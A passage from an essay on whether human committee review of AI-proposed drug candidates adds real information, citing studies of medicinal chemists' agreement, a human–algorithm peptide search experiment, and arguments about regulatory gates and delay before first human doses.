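The reviewers, their hours and their rules are the same in every row, but by the last row their approval adds almost no information. The company's written procedure would not show this.

### How far chemists agree

Measuring s and f for real reviewers would require knowing which candidates were good. Most studies of medicinal chemists have instead measured whether the chemists agree with each other, which is easier.

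In 2002, chemists at the drug company Pharmacia reviewed about 22,000 compounds that it was considering buying. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes how the compounds were split into 11 lists, with the same 250 extra compounds secretly added to each. A very experienced colleague had already rejected all 250. The 13 chemists were inconsistent about which compounds they rejected.

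In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012), Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules called fragments. One chemist accepted 7% of them and another 97%. Agreement between pairs of chemists averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 (entirely different choices) to 1 (identical choices). When chemists unknowingly saw the same fragment twice, their agreement with themselves averaged only 0.52.

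Some of this disagreement came from how the chemists understood the task. Those who said they chose only the best fragments accepted about 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted about 61%. A nomination committee could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on what a yes vote means.

Chemists agree a little more when the questions are easier. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed chemists at Novartis two molecules at a time and asked them to pick one. In two preliminary rounds, agreement between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers was about 0.6.

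Chemists can add information even when their agreement is low. If two reviewers each pass 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, either one would raise the share of good candidates from 10% in the original pool to 31% among those passed. Yet the two would give the same verdict on only 68% of candidates, barely more than the 62% expected if each passed the same number at random. Two reviewers who both copied the AI system would always agree but add no information. Unanimous approval of its candidate is reassuring only if the reviewers reached their views separately.

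The chemists' explanations were less reliable than their choices. Kutchukian and colleagues built statistical models that predicted most chemists' selections fairly well from one or two types of property, such as a fragment's size or the arrangement of its rings, but the chemists said they had used about eight on average. One chemist didn't mention size, even though it was the best predictor of that chemist's choices. The models may have missed some subtler reasoning, but the finding is a problem for any company that relies on written reasons to audit its sign-offs, because a reviewer may sincerely record reasons that had little to do with the decision.

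### Better at rejecting than at choosing

In Kutchukian and colleagues' study, at least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%. Yet on average, the chemists accepted nearly half of the fragments they saw. If that agreement reflects real knowledge, chemists know more about what fails than about what succeeds.

*The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* argues for using chemists in this way. It says that many academic groups have published compounds that only seemed to work because they interfered with the test or acted on almost everything, and that a trained chemist would have recognised many of these. The argument rests on experience, and the paper doesn't give the share of such compounds that chemists catch, but flaws of this kind are common among the top-ranked compounds on a long list.

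Knowledge of past failures can also mislead. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe (2015) wrote in Contract Pharma that he and his colleagues often reject structures only because they are unfamiliar. His best example is metformin, a widely used diabetes drug. The molecule is small, odd-looking and full of nitrogen, and it belongs to a class that few chemists have explored. An AI system that searches unfamiliar chemistry will propose more molecules like this, and reviewers may reject the good ones along with the bad.

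Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor, and people inspected some of the top-scoring ones before choosing which to test in the laboratory. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* reports that this inspection led to more potent compounds but did not raise the share that worked. Human review therefore added information about how potent a hit would be, but apparently not about whether a molecule would be a hit.

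### One expert, an algorithm and 14,000 peptides

He, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments*, tested a person and an algorithm working together. They used a database of 17,392 peptides (short chains of amino acids) whose properties other researchers had already measured. They put 14,000 in a search pool and hid the results. "Testing" a peptide meant looking up its result rather than running a new laboratory experiment.

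In each of 50 rounds, the algorithm recommended up to 50 peptides that were predicted to succeed and 50 whose predictions were most uncertain, since testing those would improve later predictions. A real expert in therapeutic peptides saw both lists with the algorithm's scores and chose 50 to test. One task was to find the 148 peptides among the 14,000 that were active against cancer, bacteria and fungi.

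With the expert, about 3.0% of the 2,500 tests found a qualifying peptide, or roughly 74 in total. The best algorithm without her found one in 1.7% of tests, or about 42, and random choice did so in 1.0%. The expert alone also did better than the algorithm alone. He et al. write that their method beat every alternative by at least 100%, but their figures show an advantage of 62% to 76% over the best algorithm in each of the three tasks.

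The gain is still large, though memory may explain part of it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the expert might have recognised peptides from earlier research. They also repeated each task 20 times on the same pool. If she made every choice herself, she reviewed at least 50,000 recommendations per task, and some must have become familiar. She would not have this advantage with a molecule that a system had just invented.

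The researchers then simulated different levels of knowledge. They replaced the expert with a volunteer who knew little about peptides and showed the volunteer the true properties of a peptide with a set probability:

| Chance of seeing the true properties | Share of qualifying peptides found |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 80% |
| 75% | About 60% |
| 25% | About 30%, nearly the same as the algorithm alone |

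The last row is the most relevant to sign-off. The volunteer had the correct answer for about a quarter of the peptides, far more certainty than any committee member has, yet the team gained almost nothing. Poor guesses about the other peptides may have cancelled the benefit. The volunteer also didn't know how often the answers would appear, and real reviewers are often just as unsure of how much they know.

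Hiding the algorithm's scores and uncertainty from the person reduced performance by more than 40%. A committee should therefore see a system's uncertainty estimate for each claim as well as its recommendation. But a bad choice in this experiment wasted one test, and the next round could correct it. A committee deciding on a first human dose doesn't get the result until someone has taken the drug.

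### If trials test every drug anyway

Drug regulators come closest to arguing that sign-off works because trials test a drug however it was discovered. The European Medicines Agency and the FDA both ask little about AI used only in discovery. REC-994 supports this view because nobody had to examine the software to find out that the drug wasn't working.

But a trial tests a drug by giving it to people, and TeGenero learned that its reasoning was wrong when six men became critically ill. Better gates before the trial also reduce the number of people who take drugs that won't help anyone. In the first example above, a company without a gate would need to test 100 candidates in people to find 10 good ones. With a gate that raised the share of good candidates to 18%, it would need to test about 55. If each Phase 1 trial enrolled 50 volunteers, the gate would reduce the number of volunteers from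 5,000 to 2,750.

Regulators can reasonably rely on trials to find out whether a drug works. They have less reason to rely on trials to find out whether the first dose is safe, because the only protection at that point is the evidence that people reviewed beforehand.

### If reviewers know only what the system tells them

Burugupalli and colleagues' conditions imply that a sign-off becomes a formality when reviewers can't challenge the system's account. Hazra and Anandaram (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, raise a similar concern about AI that matches existing drugs to new diseases. They found that proposals often lacked good evidence about mechanism, dose or safety, and that developers relied heavily on internal validation. Their proposed process checks mechanism, toxicity and real-world data before the expert review, so the expert can assess those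 results as well as the ranking.

The expert in He and colleagues' study is the best reply to this view, because she shows that a reviewer can depend on a system for the options and still use her own judgement. She could choose only from the algorithm's recommendations and saw its scores before deciding, but she still improved the results because she had knowledge of peptides that the algorithm lacked.

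The formula also treats the share of good candidates as fixed, but review may raise it, because a project team that expects hard questions may drop a weak candidate before the meeting. A committee that approves everything it sees could therefore still be useful, but only while the team believes the committee would notice a bad candidate.

This reply fails when nobody has relevant knowledge of their own, as with the volunteer in the 25% condition. Reviews of new targets come close to this, because even excellent chemists and toxicologists may know only what they have read about the target in the system's summary. The committee would then need a new experiment, which someone outside the discovery team should choose.

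### If the delay does more harm than the drug

Zhavoronkov and colleagues want to minimise human interaction partly because it causes downtime. Seal, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents in Drug Discovery*, describe repeated planning meetings, presentations and deliberation as a major bottleneck. Many of these researchers work for companies that build AI tools for drug discovery, and one works for a venture capital firm. Zhavoronkov and colleagues still want a person at the handover to patients, so neither paper clearly supports removing that gate.

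The strongest version of the argument is about patients waiting for treatment. Suppose a drug has a one-in-ten chance of working and would save 1,000 lives a year if it did. Delaying it by thirty days would lead to about eight more deaths on average. Most Phase 1 trials are small and seriously harm no one, so a thirty-day review could cause more deaths than it prevents.

But few drugs save that many lives, and a thirty-day review rarely delays a drug by thirty days, because the sponsor can prepare the clinic and recruit volunteers in the meantime. If Singh is right that most delays occur at hospitals and clinics, removing the FDA's review would save little time.

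Whether a gate is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is at that stage. With the original numbers, reviewers who see 100 candidates stop 54 bad ones and 2 good ones, or 27 bad for each good. Leaving delay aside, the gate is worthwhile if losing a good candidate is less than 27 times as harmful as letting a bad one through.

Letting a bad molecule through inside the discovery loop may cost $1,000 for a laboratory test, while a good molecule could be worth hundreds of times that. The same reviewers would do more harm than good there, even if their time were free. At the review before a first human dose, letting a bad candidate through can cost millions of dollars and injure people, so reviewers with the same error rates could easily justify a month's delay. A company that wants to move faster should remove the meetings about which molecules to test next and give the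 time it saves to the people who review the first dose.
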